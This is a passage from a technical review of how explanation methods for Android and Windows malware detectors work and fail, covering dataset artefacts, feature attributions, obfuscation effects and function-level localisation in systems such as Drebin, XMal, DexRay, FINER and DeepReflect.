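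The most telling experiment swapped the periods after training. The Drebin model trained on old malware and new benign apps classified only 14% of new malware and old benign apps correctly. The model trained on new malware and old benign apps got 9% in the reverse test, while random guessing would get 50%. A detector that judged apps only by age would get every one wrong, so age seems to account for most of these verdicts.

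A single explanation would not make this obvious. With old malware, one of the top features was `getDeviceId`, a call that reads the phone's unique identifier. An analyst would find this convincing, because spyware often collects that identifier. But Google discouraged the call from 2017 on, and with new malware it had almost no importance. Reading the identifier is real behaviour, but the call was so informative here largely because the malware was old. Someone writing the same spyware in 2019 would probably have used a different call.

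Taking malware and benign apps from the same years helps but may not be enough. Even when all apps came from 2018 to 2020, the ten most important features included a retired one for 90% of the malware, compared with 37% of the benign apps. Malware authors may reuse old code more often. If so, the age of the code is a real difference between the two groups, but it doesn't describe what the malware does.

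### When all the malware is packed

Packing is another property that differs between malware and benign files without being malicious. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) built six datasets of Windows files, each with 4,396 packed malware files and 4,396 benign files, and raised the share of benign files that were packed from none to all in steps of 20 percentage points. Their detector was TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, which selected from about 56,000 features such as header fields, strings and short byte sequences.

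Mohammed and Zhang explained the detector with TRUSTEE, a tool that trains small decision trees to imitate a detector and reports which features the best tree uses. They ran it five times per dataset, looked up the top features in the files, and judged with security experts whether each reflected behaviour. By their count, 85% to 90% of these features did not.

When no benign file was packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string `QQSV`. It looks like text, but the bytes are instructions:

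| Byte | As text | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Q | `push ecx` |
| 51 | Q | `push ecx` |
| 53 | S | `push ebx` |
| 56 | V | `push esi` |

The sequence saves register contents, and Mohammed and Zhang trace it to Microsoft's compiler. It occurred in 3,018 of the benign files but in fewer than 400 of the malware files, where packing had hidden most of the code. The detector had thus learned to associate visible output from a common compiler with benign files.

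Once some benign files were packed too, the detector relied mostly on pieces of digital certificates. One was the byte sequence `01 05 05 07 03 08`, the end of a standard code that allows a certificate to be used for time-stamping. In one run on the dataset where 40% of the benign files were packed, this sequence appeared in 61% of the unpacked benign files, 67% of the packed ones and 4% of the malware. The detector still relied mostly on certificates when every file was packed. The study's most useful result is that removing one artefact led the detector to rely on another.

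None of the datasets contained unpacked malware, so the malicious code was compressed or encrypted in practically every case, and the detector had little behaviour to learn from. The results therefore don't show that detectors rely on artefacts over behaviour when both are available. A fair test would need malware whose code is visible.

Mohammed and Zhang also report the same pattern for XGBoost, a detector made of many decision trees. But for the dataset without packed benign files, its top five features are the same as TabNet's and their scores match to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. On a second collection of Windows files, the imitation tree relied entirely on a single feature in two of three runs. A detector with accuracy above 95% is unlikely to be that simple, so the tree probably imitated it poorly.

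### Removing the artefacts from the data

Explanations are most useful here when they make someone distrust the data. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues trained two detectors on logs of what Windows programs do when they run, which should capture behaviour directly. SHAP scores showed why both detectors reached 100% accuracy.

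For the first detector, every correctly classified benign program had no recorded file or registry events. These programs included Word and Chrome, which can't work without opening files. The logging tool had been losing events because they arrived faster than it could save them. After Gwak and colleagues collected the benign logs again, accuracy was still 99.6%. But the malware had run in a virtual machine and the benign programs on ordinary computers, so part of that score may come from the difference between the machines.

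That difference was the problem for the second detector, which classified PowerShell scripts. Benign scripts had produced an average of 235 events of one file-system type, and malicious scripts 23. When the team ran both kinds in the same environment, the averages were 35 and 36. After another round of collection on several machines, accuracy fell to 85%, which is presumably closer to what the detector can learn from behaviour.

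*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) is a more systematic attempt. In a pilot, the year in a file's compilation timestamp separated the malware from the benign files with an AUC of 0.83, and the name of the build tools did so with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. Either one would make a weak detector look fairly good. The timestamp is in the COFF header, so a byte-level network that concentrates on headers could easily pick it up.

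Their detector doesn't read bytes. Analysis tools write a text summary of each program, a language model reads the summary, and a small classifier uses the model's internal numbers. Basciano and colleagues removed the artefacts before the model received anything:

- They deleted timestamps, file names, hashes, antivirus results and the names of build tools.
- They replaced unusual section names, most library names, years and build paths with neutral labels.
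- They chose benign files of the same kinds as the malware, such as 32-bit programs or libraries.
- They kept only one file from each group with identical code, which removed 79.8% of the malware in their main collection.

The detector still achieved an AUC of 0.9943 with some details rewritten, and restoring the original details raised it by only 0.0012. This is encouraging because it means the detector doesn't need those details. The small gain can't mean much more than that, because the AUC could have risen by at most 0.0057, and 0.0012 is about a fifth of that amount.

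Other artefacts may also have survived. Basciano and colleagues acknowledge that summaries with decompiled functions averaged 6,229 tokens for benign programs and 4,385 for malware. When they tested which parts of the summary mattered, the description of the file's sections (their names, sizes, randomness and access rights) was nearly enough by itself to distinguish malware from benign programs. If a detector can separate the classes almost as well from a file's layout as from its capabilities, an analyst has little reason to believe that capabilities decided the verdict.

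The same detector found 90.9% of the malware in the main test but only 51.9% in a collection from 2017. It still ranked that malware well above benign files, with an AUC of 0.947, so the lower detection rate was largely due to an alarm threshold that no longer suited the new files.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far start from parts of the input, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. A single activation often contributes to several unrelated patterns, so the autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

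If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes features c and tries to rebuild x from them:

```
c  = σ(Mx + b)
x̂  = Mᵀc
minimise  ‖x − x̂‖² + α·S(c)
```

M and b are learned weights, σ is a simple non-linear function, and S(c) is a penalty for using many features. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Nobody appears to have published work applying this method to a malware detector. The nearest case is bug detection. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used existing autoencoders for two general language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They ran buggy and repaired versions of Java functions through the models and picked the features that differed most between versions. They then trained a random forest to tell buggy functions from repaired ones using only these features.

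The best F1 scores on the three datasets were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67, higher than those of language models the team had trained specifically for the task. However, the 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, which has 90 bugs and 180 function versions, and was measured on a test set of about 36 versions, a fifth of the total. One GPT-2 feature was most active where a function assembled a database address, and the bug was a misplaced slash in that address.

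Such features also may not reflect anything a model has learned. Melo and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders find equally readable features in untrained language models with random weights. Their own features could therefore reflect superficial patterns in the text of the functions. Running the same test on an untrained model would be a good way to check this.

An autoencoder trained on a malware detector might also miss the malicious behaviour. *SAGE* (2026) describes this problem for a language model that looks for security vulnerabilities in code. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations as a whole, so it keeps strong features such as syntax but can drop the faint, rare signs of a vulnerability while barely increasing the reconstruction error. Malicious behaviour may be just as rare within an app. The autoencoder might then learn a clear feature for the compiler,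 which leaves traces throughout the code, and none for the one function that sends the contact list to a server.

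## API calls and permissions as readable inputs

Some Android detectors take only inputs that already have names, such as the permission `SEND_SMS` or the API call `sendTextMessage()`. This avoids the work of trying to name what a sparse autoencoder finds in unlabelled numbers, and an analyst can look up the input behind each importance score in Android's documentation. But someone has to decide which inputs to collect, and an analyst who knows a function's name may still not know what an app uses it for.

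### Drebin's weighted checklist

The best-known detector of this kind is Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, designed to run on the phone itself. It collects eight sets of text strings from an app's manifest and disassembled code:

| Feature set | Taken from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | Telephony |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | `SEND_SMS` |
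| App components | Manifest | Names of the app's screens and background services |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | `BOOT_COMPLETED`, which Android sends after the phone starts |
| Restricted API calls | Code | Calls that need a permission |
| Used permissions | Both | Requested permissions that a call in the code needs |
| Suspicious API calls | Code | `getDeviceId()`, `Runtime.exec()` |
| Network addresses | Code | The host name of a server |

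The 129,013 apps in the study contained about 545,000 different strings, so each app becomes a row of 545,000 ones and zeros, nearly all of them zeros. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two classes, then learns a weight w_s for each string s. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains, and Drebin flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold t:

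```
f(x) = Σ w_s   over all strings s in app x
malicious if f(x) > t
```

Suppose the flashlight app contains five strings and the threshold is 1.00. The first three weights below are Arp and colleagues' averages for a malware family called FakeInstaller, and the other two are made up:

| String | Weight |
|---|---|
| Permission `SEND_SMS` | 0.84 |
| API call `sendTextMessage` | 0.52 |
| Permission `READ_PHONE_STATE` | 0.50 |
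| Camera hardware | −0.30 |
| Name of a settings screen | −0.20 |
| **Score** | **1.36** |

The score is above 1.00, so Drebin flags the app. To explain the result, it inserts the strings with the largest positive weights into template sentences such as "App uses suspicious API call" followed by the call's name.

An explanation like this has very high fidelity because deleting a string lowers the score by exactly its weight, whatever else the app contains. Without `SEND_SMS`, the flashlight app would score 0.52 and pass. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, with an empty app as the baseline, also give each string its weight, so the attribution methods no longer disagree.

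The linear score is less suited to combinations. Arp and colleagues write that they would ideally have learned logical rules, such as "has this permission and that hardware", but that inferring them from real data is hard. A weighted sum can approximate such a rule. If reading messages and sending data each add 0.6 and the threshold is 1.00, neither is enough to flag an app alone, but the two together are. However, a third string worth 0.5 could then replace either of them, even if it is unrelated to messages.

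In Arp and colleagues' tests, Drebin detected 94% of malware while flagging 1% of benign apps. Its explanations often matched what was known about a malware family. For GoldDream, the five strings with the highest average weights included the intent for an incoming text message, a call that reads the subscriber's identity and the host name of the malware's server. An analyst can infer from these that the app may pass on information about messages. Warnecke and colleagues used the top-scoring opcodes for the same family to find a function, but they still had to read it.

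But the five strings can overlap in meaning. For FakeInstaller, four of the top five concern text messages: two API calls, the text-message permission, and the telephony hardware, which Android adds automatically when an app requests that permission.

### How much do five strings explain?

In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) retrained Drebin on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and on a close copy of its original dataset. It still detected malware well, with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.979, but its explanations had several weaknesses.

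A weight of 0.97 doesn't show an analyst how much of the verdict a string accounts for, because the number of strings with positive weights ranged from four to more than a hundred per app. A list of five strings is complete for an app that has only five, but covers about a twentieth of the evidence for an app that has a hundred with similar weights.

The top five strings also varied within families. The lists for 142 samples of the DroidKungFu family contained 48 different strings. Daoudi and colleagues count this against Drebin, but the objection seems weak because the weights are the same for every app, so two samples can get different lists only if they contain different strings. The lists may be perfectly faithful and still describe the family poorly.

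A more serious problem is that between 89% and 94% of the strings were component names and network addresses, most of which the app's developer chose. When the team renamed a single screen in one malware app, Drebin no longer flagged the app, although it worked exactly as before. The name had served as a fingerprint of reused code, but in an explanation it would have looked like any other entry.

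Nearly all the strings were also unnecessary. On the 2019 data, 73 of them gave an F1 score of 0.972, compared with 0.979 for all 1.23 million. The 2019 result is weaker evidence because 79% of that year's malware belonged to one family, but on the other datasets, just 241 to 1,183 strings were enough to come within about 0.01 of the full score.

### Extending the method to non-linear models

A non-linear detector has no fixed weight for each string. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, replace the weight with the gradient at the app in question. Plain gradients often give high scores to strings the app doesn't contain, so they multiply each gradient by the input, which is 0 for an absent string. They then divide by the total so that the sizes add up to 100%:

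```
ν_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i
r_i = ν_i / Σ |ν_j|
```

For a linear score, the gradient is the weight, so this gives Drebin's own explanation as shares of a total, which answers the complaint about raw weights. The ten highest-ranked strings made up 88% of the total for one benign app. For a sample of the Plankton family they made up only 21%, so an analyst can see that the list leaves out most of the evidence.

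A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps. Melis and colleagues therefore trained a smooth model to imitate the forest and explained the smooth model instead. The two models gave the same label to more than 99% of test apps, although models can agree on labels for different reasons.

A linear SVM using Drebin's inputs flagged an app from the SmsWatcher family that a random forest using the same inputs missed. Three component names, one of them `SMSForwarder`, supplied 29% of the SVM's total. These names look like descriptions of behaviour, but a developer could call the same components anything. Each name occurred in only 0.04% of the malware and in practically no benign apps, so the SVM had most likely memorised this family's names.

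The signs of the scores can be harder to interpret than the names. In the same SmsWatcher app, the permission to receive text messages counted as evidence that the app was benign, with a score of −4.8%. Yet 38% of the malware requested this permission, compared with 2.4% of the benign apps. This is probably because malware often has several text-message features at once, and the negative weight corrects for counting nearly the same evidence repeatedly. An analyst who sees the negative score could easily conclude, wrongly, that the permission is more common in benign apps.

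### XMal's attention layer and descriptions

XMal, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, developed, goes a step further and writes a short description of the malicious behaviour. Its input is a checklist of 97 API calls and 61 permissions, which the researchers selected from 2,114 candidates. An attention layer first gives each of the 158 features a weight α, and an ordinary neural network then classifies the weighted features:

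```
e_j = Σ x_k × w_kj            (sum over all features k)
α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ exp(e_k)
c_j = α_j × x_j
verdict = network(c)
```

The first line lets every feature in the app influence the weight of every other, so XMal accounts for related features such as `SEND_SMS` and `sendTextMessage()`. The second line makes the weights positive and sum to 1. XMal drops the features the app doesn't have and keeps the six with the largest weights.

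Fixed rules then convert these features into text. Wu and colleagues shortened the entries in Android's documentation to phrases such as "Collect IMEI" (the phone's identifier), merged similar phrases, and mapped the merged phrases to ten common malicious behaviours. For a sample of the Adrd family, the six features became three phrases: access the internet, collect identifiers and location, and start when the phone boots. The final description was that the app launches at startup, collects information and sends it to a remote server.

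The researchers evaluated the descriptions by splitting them and the experts' reports into small "concepts" and calculating an F1 score for the overlap. The Adrd description contained five of the report's six concepts and nothing extra, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 5/6 and an F1 score of 0.91. The average over the malware they tested was 0.80. FakeInstaller scored only 0.33, mainly because XMal used up to six features to describe malware whose reports listed one or two behaviours. But some of the extra concepts were correct. A manual check of one FakeInstaller sample confirmed that it collected information and kept running in the background, neither of which the report mentioned.

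Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate descriptions of 16 samples by comparing them with expert reports. They recruited 33 participants and kept 30 responses after excluding any completed in under five minutes. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good". The participants didn't examine the apps, so the survey measured how similar the descriptions seemed to the reports, not whether they help an analyst. Six analysts from the organisation that had helped write the reports also took part.

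XMal's fixed rules can produce wrong descriptions. A sample called xunbaikew1 collects the user's contacts and texts each of them a link to download the app. XMal identified the right features, including `SEND_SMS`, but described the app as sending messages to premium-rate numbers. The permission doesn't indicate who receives the messages. The hand-written rule linked it to premium-rate fraud because that fraud was common in malware.

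XMal's features matched the expert reports better on average than Drebin's or LIME's across 170 malware samples. Drebin's top feature in all five published examples was `Intent.action.MAIN`, which marks the screen that opens when a user starts the app. Practically every app has such a screen, so the feature doesn't help an analyst.

This is weaker evidence for XMal than it appears. Wu and colleagues had rebuilt Drebin with 422 features instead of about 545,000, and `Intent.action.MAIN` is not among the top five features Arp and colleagues list for any of four malware families. More importantly, matching an expert report doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If the rebuilt Drebin relied on `Intent.action.MAIN`, a faithful explanation had to include it.

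XMal's own fidelity is uncertain. Wu and colleagues argue that its weights involve no approximation because they are part of the network. But a feature with a large α can still have no effect on the later layers, or push them towards a benign verdict, and α is positive either way. Removing a feature also changes the weights of all the others. The study doesn't include a deletion test, which could have shown whether the six features decided the verdict.

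XMal classified 98.35% of its test apps correctly. The benign apps were all from 2019, while over a third of the malware came from the Drebin dataset, which covers 2010 to 2012. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch can inflate accuracy.

### API calls from the call graph

Soi and colleagues leave out permissions because they consider API calls more closely tied to behaviour. They extract an app's call graph, starting from the points where the user or Android can enter the app, and keep only calls to 11 Android packages, such as those for telephony, location and networking. They then select 20 of these calls per app using TF-IDF, a text-search formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. A convolutional network classifies the app from these 20 calls, and SHAP scores how much each call contributed to the result.

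The dataset had 26,913 malicious and 21,459 benign apps, and the network classified about 87% of the test apps correctly. For one spyware app, four of the five highest-scoring calls read the phone's Wi-Fi details or the identifiers of the nearest cell tower, which can reveal the phone's location. The highest-scoring call, however, only opens a file inside the app's own package.

The clearest result came from LockerPin, ransomware that locks the phone and changes its PIN. Soi and colleagues' explanation for one sample included `lockNow` and `resetPassword`. XMal's list for the same app contained the internet permission, `WAKE_LOCK` (a permission to keep the phone awake) and a call that reads data. The list could not have included locking because none of XMal's 158 features concerns it.

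Soi and colleagues' own list is also incomplete because it has no Java packages, which contain the standard functions for encryption and for opening a web connection. If ransomware encrypted files instead of locking the screen, the encryption calls could not appear in the explanation. Soi and colleagues suggest using both systems together, which makes sense because the two lists overlapped so little.

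The apps' age may again account for part of the accuracy. By their yearly counts, about 93% of the dated malware is from 2015 or earlier, while about two-thirds of the dated benign apps are from 2016 or later. When they trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, performance on malware dropped sharply from 2016. They suspect the cause was Android's switch to a different Java library that year, but their features exclude Java's own packages, so the shortage of recent malware, which they also mention, seems a better explanation.

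### What a name leaves out

A requested permission shows what Android would allow an app to do, not what the app does. Drebin has a separate feature set for used permissions, the ones the code needs, but its explanations usually show the analyst requested permissions instead. Requested permissions were among the top five features for all 20 of the largest malware families, while used permissions were among them for only one family. The two sets largely duplicate each other, so the SVM may have put the weight on the requested version.

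An API call in the code is better evidence, but it may be in library code that the app never runs. Tracing calls from the app's entry points, as Soi and colleagues do, should exclude some of these calls. It can also exclude real behaviour, because call graphs often lack edges to functions that Android itself calls.

Names also come without arguments. In simplified form, premium-rate fraud and xunbaikew1's chain message look like this:

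```
sendTextMessage(premium_number, "SUBSCRIBE")
sendTextMessage(contact.number, download_link)
```

Both lines set the same input feature, as does code that sends a friend a message the user typed. The input features also omit the order of calls and the flow of data.

The remaining choice is between a closed list of features and an open one. XMal uses a closed list of 158 features, each with a documented meaning, but it misses any behaviour the list doesn't cover. Drebin collects whatever component names and addresses it finds, so it can pick up a new server or service without anyone updating a list. However, about nine-tenths of its features are names with no documented meaning. Both problems limit what an analyst can learn from the features, and a better scoring method would not remove them.

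### A detector without names

Malware detectors can perform well without readable inputs. DexRay's network receives only the shrunken strip of grey pixels, in which no API call or permission is recognisable. Daoudi and colleagues compared it with Drebin, which does use readable inputs, on 61,809 malicious and 96,994 benign apps from January 2019 to May 2020. Both reached an accuracy of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.96. When they trained DexRay on apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from 2020, its F1 score was 0.98.

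The researchers were wary of this success and questioned whether malicious behaviour could be so easy to distinguish. They recalled an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. They worried that image-based detectors might not learn patterns a human could interpret as signs of malice.

Their obfuscation experiment supports this concern. They used a tool called Obfuscapk to rewrite the apps in seven ways: renaming classes, fields and functions, encrypting strings, adding extra versions of functions, routing calls through intermediate functions, and replacing direct calls with reflection, in which the app looks up a function by name while it runs. The table gives recall, the share of malware each detector found:

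| Test apps | DexRay | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Obfuscated versions of training apps | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Obfuscated versions of other apps | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| The same, after adding obfuscated versions of 25% of the training apps | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The same, after adding obfuscated versions of all training apps | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The second row is the most revealing because DexRay had trained on the original versions of the same apps. If the obfuscation tool worked properly, the obfuscated versions behaved the same as the originals. DexRay still missed 83% of the malware, and its accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for labelling every app benign. What it had learned depended much more on how the code was written than on what the code did.

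Adding obfuscated apps to DexRay's training data restored its detection rate without reducing performance on ordinary apps, but it doesn't make DexRay easier to explain. The same tool produced the obfuscated apps for both training and testing, using the same seven changes. DexRay may therefore have learned to recognise that tool's output, and its detection rate could drop again on apps obfuscated with another tool.

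### Which names survive obfuscation and packing

Daoudi and colleagues attribute Drebin's resilience to features that obfuscation doesn't affect, such as requested permissions. Android has to read the manifest to know what an app may do, so an app can't hide its permission requests from the phone, and a detector can read them too. The names in the code are less secure:

| Technique | Names it can remove | Names that usually remain |
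|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The app's own classes and functions, sometimes its components | API calls, permissions, web addresses |
| String encryption | Web addresses and other text | API calls, permissions |
| Reflection | The function in a particular call | Permissions, the general calls that perform reflection |
| Packing | Almost everything in the hidden DEX code | Permissions, the calls that load the hidden code |
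| Native code | API calls that would otherwise be in the DEX code | Permissions, some names in the native library |

Reflection turns a function's name into an ordinary string, which an analyst can still read unless the app also encrypts it. It isn't clear from the DexRay study whether the tool applied reflection to calls to Android's functions or only to those within the app. If it changed only calls within the app, Drebin also kept most of its API names, and the experiment was easier for Drebin than the list of seven changes suggests.

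The study measured detection, not explanations, so it doesn't show what happened to Drebin's top five features. If API calls and addresses do disappear, the explanation has to rely more on permissions, whose names survive best but are among the least specific. For example, "Requests permission to send text messages" is still readable, but it is also true of many harmless apps.

Some call names at least show an analyst that an app is hiding code, but not what that code does. Drebin records calls that load additional code or decrypt data, and Arp and colleagues point out that this can help it detect hidden code it can't analyse.

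Native code caused some of XMal's few failures. XMal missed three of the 170 malware samples Wu and colleagues tested it on. Two contained their malicious behaviour in native libraries or other bundled files, which XMal doesn't read, and the third had no manifest. XMal found no key features in any of the three, so it couldn't offer an explanation either. The researchers had left native and reflective calls out of the checklist partly because Android's documentation has no descriptions of them to turn into phrases, so requiring readable inputs narrowed what XMal could detect.

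Packing can even make a missing API name the main evidence of malware. In the 2019 data from Daoudi and colleagues' study of Drebin, a detector whose only feature was `getSystemService` reached an F1 score of 0.795. Apps routinely use this call to reach many of the phone's functions. It occurred in 97.7% of the benign apps but only 17.3% of the malware. The detector found 82.7% of the malware, exactly the share without the call, so it evidently flagged every app that lacked it.

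The most common malware family in that dataset was Jiagu, which is also the name of a commercial packer. Many of these apps were therefore probably packed, which would have hidden their ordinary API calls. Drebin's explanations list only strings that an app contains, and Melis and colleagues' method gives absent strings a score of zero. Neither method could show an analyst that the detector had flagged an app because a common call was missing.

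## Locating malicious code in functions, classes and control flow

An explanation from Drebin may include `sendTextMessage()`, but an analyst still has to search the app for every function that calls it. Localisation means finding the functions or classes that carry out the malicious behaviour. It doesn't require naming that behaviour, because an analyst can open the function and read what it does.

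A function is a better unit than an opcode for locating malicious code, because it has a definite start and end and analysts' tools decompile it as a whole. He and colleagues asked five experienced malware analysts whether highlighted functions or highlighted opcodes would be more useful, and all five chose functions. A class, which groups several functions, is coarser but can be safer, because a compiler sometimes splits one function from the source code into several. A piece of a graph also shows how functions or blocks of instructions connect, and the five analysts suggested adding such connections to the list of functions.

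### From opcode scores to function scores

Attribution methods such as integrated gradients score each of DAMD's opcodes separately, so someone has to decide how to pool the scores within a function. Suppose an app has these four functions:

| Function | Opcode scores | Sum | Sum ignoring signs | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `drawScreen` | 300 opcodes at 0.01 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
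| `uploadContacts` | 20 at 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `parseDate` | one at 0.50, 24 at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| `showHelp` | 40 at −0.10 | −4.0 | 4.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each way of pooling puts a different function first. The sum puts `drawScreen` first because it is long. The mean puts `uploadContacts` first, which is correct here, but in another app a function with only two opcodes could come first if both happen to score highly. The maximum depends on a single opcode, so one noisy score can decide the ranking.

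He et al. sum the absolute values of the scores. In this example, their method would direct the analyst to `showHelp`, although every opcode in it pushed the verdict towards "benign". Setting negative scores to zero before summing avoids this problem but still favours long functions.

They compared their sum with a cruder method, which counts how many of the highest-scoring opcodes each function contains. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked functions and measured how far the malware score fell. The drop was 55% smaller with the cruder method for DAMD and 31% smaller for a Windows detector. On average, fewer than half of the functions selected by the two methods were the same. The choice of pooling method evidently matters a good deal, but they didn't test the mean or the maximum.

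Methods that blank out parts of the input, such as LIME, can blank out whole functions and score each one directly, so they don't need pooling. For DAMD, this cut LIME's running time by about 90% and LEMNA's by 99%. It also made Shapley values feasible to compute, whereas the computer had run out of memory when the unit was a single opcode.

### FINER

FINER, the system that He and colleagues built, changes both the explanation and the detector. A security expert first chooses the unit of explanation, called an intelligible component, and supplies a program that divides files into such units. The expert also sets how many units an analyst is willing to read. The researchers tested FINER on three neural networks:

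| Detector | What it detects | Input | Dataset | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | Android malware | Opcode sequence | 12,807 benign and 4,742 malicious apps, 2017–2019 | Function |
| DR-VGG | Windows malware | 18 numbers for each of 20,000 blocks of instructions | 23,307 benign and 36,396 malicious files | Function |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable source code | Sequence of tokens | 29,313 safe and 10,444 vulnerable code fragments | Token, such as a variable name |

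FINER then retrains the detector on altered copies of its own training files. Plain gradients pick the most important functions in each file that the detector flags, about 25 on average for the two malware detectors. The program replaces some of the code with code from benign files and gives the result a label:

- Malware without its important functions gets the label "benign".
- Malware in which only the important functions are original keeps the label "malicious".
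- False alarms keep the label "benign", whichever part the program replaces.

The retraining minimises the ordinary classification error L on the original files plus the error on these three sets, with weights λ:

```
L(original files)
  + λ1 · L(malware without important functions, benign)
  + λ2 · L(malware with the rest replaced, malicious)
  + λ3 · L(altered false alarms, benign)
```

FINER is based on the idea that malware should look benign once its malicious code is removed, and a benign app should look malicious once that code is inserted. This is attractive because nobody has to label individual functions. But FINER uses the detector's own gradients to choose which functions count as important. If the detector relies on an advertising library, FINER removes the library, labels the remaining malware "benign", and may strengthen that reliance. The altered false alarms could counteract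 this only if the detector also flags benign apps that contain the library.

For the explanation itself, FINER combines up to six attribution methods and weights them separately for each file. It replaces the k functions that a method ranks highest and measures the fall in the malware score f:

```
drop_k = f(file) − f(file with its top k functions replaced)
```

A method's weight is proportional to how much its top functions lower the score. If one method's top functions lower it by 0.30 and another's by 0.10, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

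The same drop, averaged over test files, is the study's measure of fidelity. It is a variant of descriptive accuracy that replaces whole functions. The malware detectors lost 25 functions per file and VulDeePecker lost 10 tokens:

| Detector | Integrated gradients, original detector | Integrated gradients, retrained detector | Six methods combined, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 0.130 | 0.159 | 0.178 |
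| DR-VGG | 0.103 | 0.187 | 0.208 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.395 | 0.475 | 0.592 |

Retraining improved all six methods on all three detectors, by between 3% and 82%. FINER's weighting then added about 5% to 30% compared with summing the methods' scores. The detectors didn't become less accurate, and DR-VGG's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.4%.

Some of the gain from FINER's retraining is expected, because retraining teaches the detector to lower its score when important functions are removed, and the test measures that same drop. But FINER used only plain gradients during retraining, and the other five methods also improved on files the detector hadn't trained on, so the result isn't entirely circular.

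The drops are also small in absolute terms. Replacing 25 functions lowered DAMD's malware score by less than 0.2. A drop of 0.5 took about 1,000 functions for DAMD and 350 for DR-VGG, even after retraining. No analyst will read 1,000 functions to understand one verdict. The evidence may be spread thinly across the app, or several groups of functions may each be enough for the verdict. Either way, a list of 25 functions leaves out most of the explanation.

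The original DR-VGG was even worse. Its average malware score rose as the researchers replaced more of the supposedly important functions. They conclude that the model based most of its decisions on artefacts.

### Functions that look unusual

DeepReflect, a tool for Windows malware, uses an autoencoder instead of a malware detector. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) trained theirs only on benign programs, so it should rebuild ordinary code well and code unlike anything in its training set poorly.

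The input describes up to 20,000 blocks of instructions by 18 numbers each. Ten of these count API calls in categories such as networking, files and the Windows registry. Six count types of instruction, and two describe the block's place in the control-flow graph. If x_i is one of a block's 18 numbers and x̂_i is the rebuilt value, then

```
error of a block    = average of (x_i − x̂_i)² over the 18 numbers
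score of a function = sum of the errors of its blocks
```

This approach requires no malware for training, so it can highlight a kind of attack that nobody has catalogued. But unusual code isn't necessarily malicious. Downing and colleagues acknowledge that if the training set contained no networking programs, every network function would stand out. Conversely, including remote-desktop software in the training set could hide the remote-control functions of malware. A similar tool for Android trained on backup apps might well find nothing unusual in spyware that uploads text messages.

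DeepReflect reports that it reduces the number of functions an analyst has to examine by 85% on average. It also found 80% of the malicious functions in three test programs, compared with 43% for CAPA, a tool that uses hand-written rules. CAPA missed a function that records keystrokes, for example, because the malware looks up the names of the API calls only while it runs.

The 80%, however, is more a target than a result, because the researchers chose a separate error threshold for each test program so that DeepReflect would find 80% of that program's malicious functions. An analyst with new malware can't do this without already knowing which functions are malicious. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold. Here it is the chance that a random malicious function ranks above a random benign one.

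He and colleagues compared FINER with DeepReflect on the same three programs, which consist of 13 files. Averaged over the files, FINER's AUC was 0.90 and DeepReflect's was 0.78, and FINER did better on 11 of the 13. Integrated gradients on a Windows classifier without FINER reached an average of 0.68.

One of the two exceptions may be an error in the paper. The file has 107 functions, of which one is malicious, so the AUC depends only on that function's rank:

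```
AUC = (107 − rank) / 106
```

FINER ranked the function 11th, which gives an AUC of 0.906, matching the reported value. The paper states that DeepReflect ranked it 41st, which would give 0.62, but lists its AUC as 0.957. If the rank is correct, FINER did better on this file too.

In a file that steals Windows passwords from memory, the two functions FINER ranked highest contain the main logic for decrypting and copying the passwords. The five analysts preferred FINER's explanation to DeepReflect's for every file they examined and gave it an average rating of 4 out of 5. But they rated the explanations after reading the code, and the study didn't measure whether analysts who start with FINER's list finish sooner.

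### Subgraphs that show order and conditions

A list of functions doesn't show how the code inside them fits together. Take a simplified version of the night-time trigger in MoonSms, the greetings app with malware inserted into it:

```
A:  read the hour
    if it is between 5 am and 11 pm, go to C
B:  sendTextMessage(server_number, data)
C:  return
```

An API list for this code contains one call that reads the clock and one that sends a message. An explanation that selects blocks A and B and the arrow between them shows that the app sends the message only at night. If it selects only B, the analyst learns where the sending call is but not when it runs.

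Detectors that take graphs as input are usually graph neural networks. Such a network gives each node a list of numbers, called its embedding, and repeatedly updates it using the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. *CFGExplainer*, by Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, explains a graph neural network that sorts the control-flow graphs of Windows programs into 11 malware families and one benign class. Each node is a block of instructions described by 12 numbers, such as how many calls and constants it contains.

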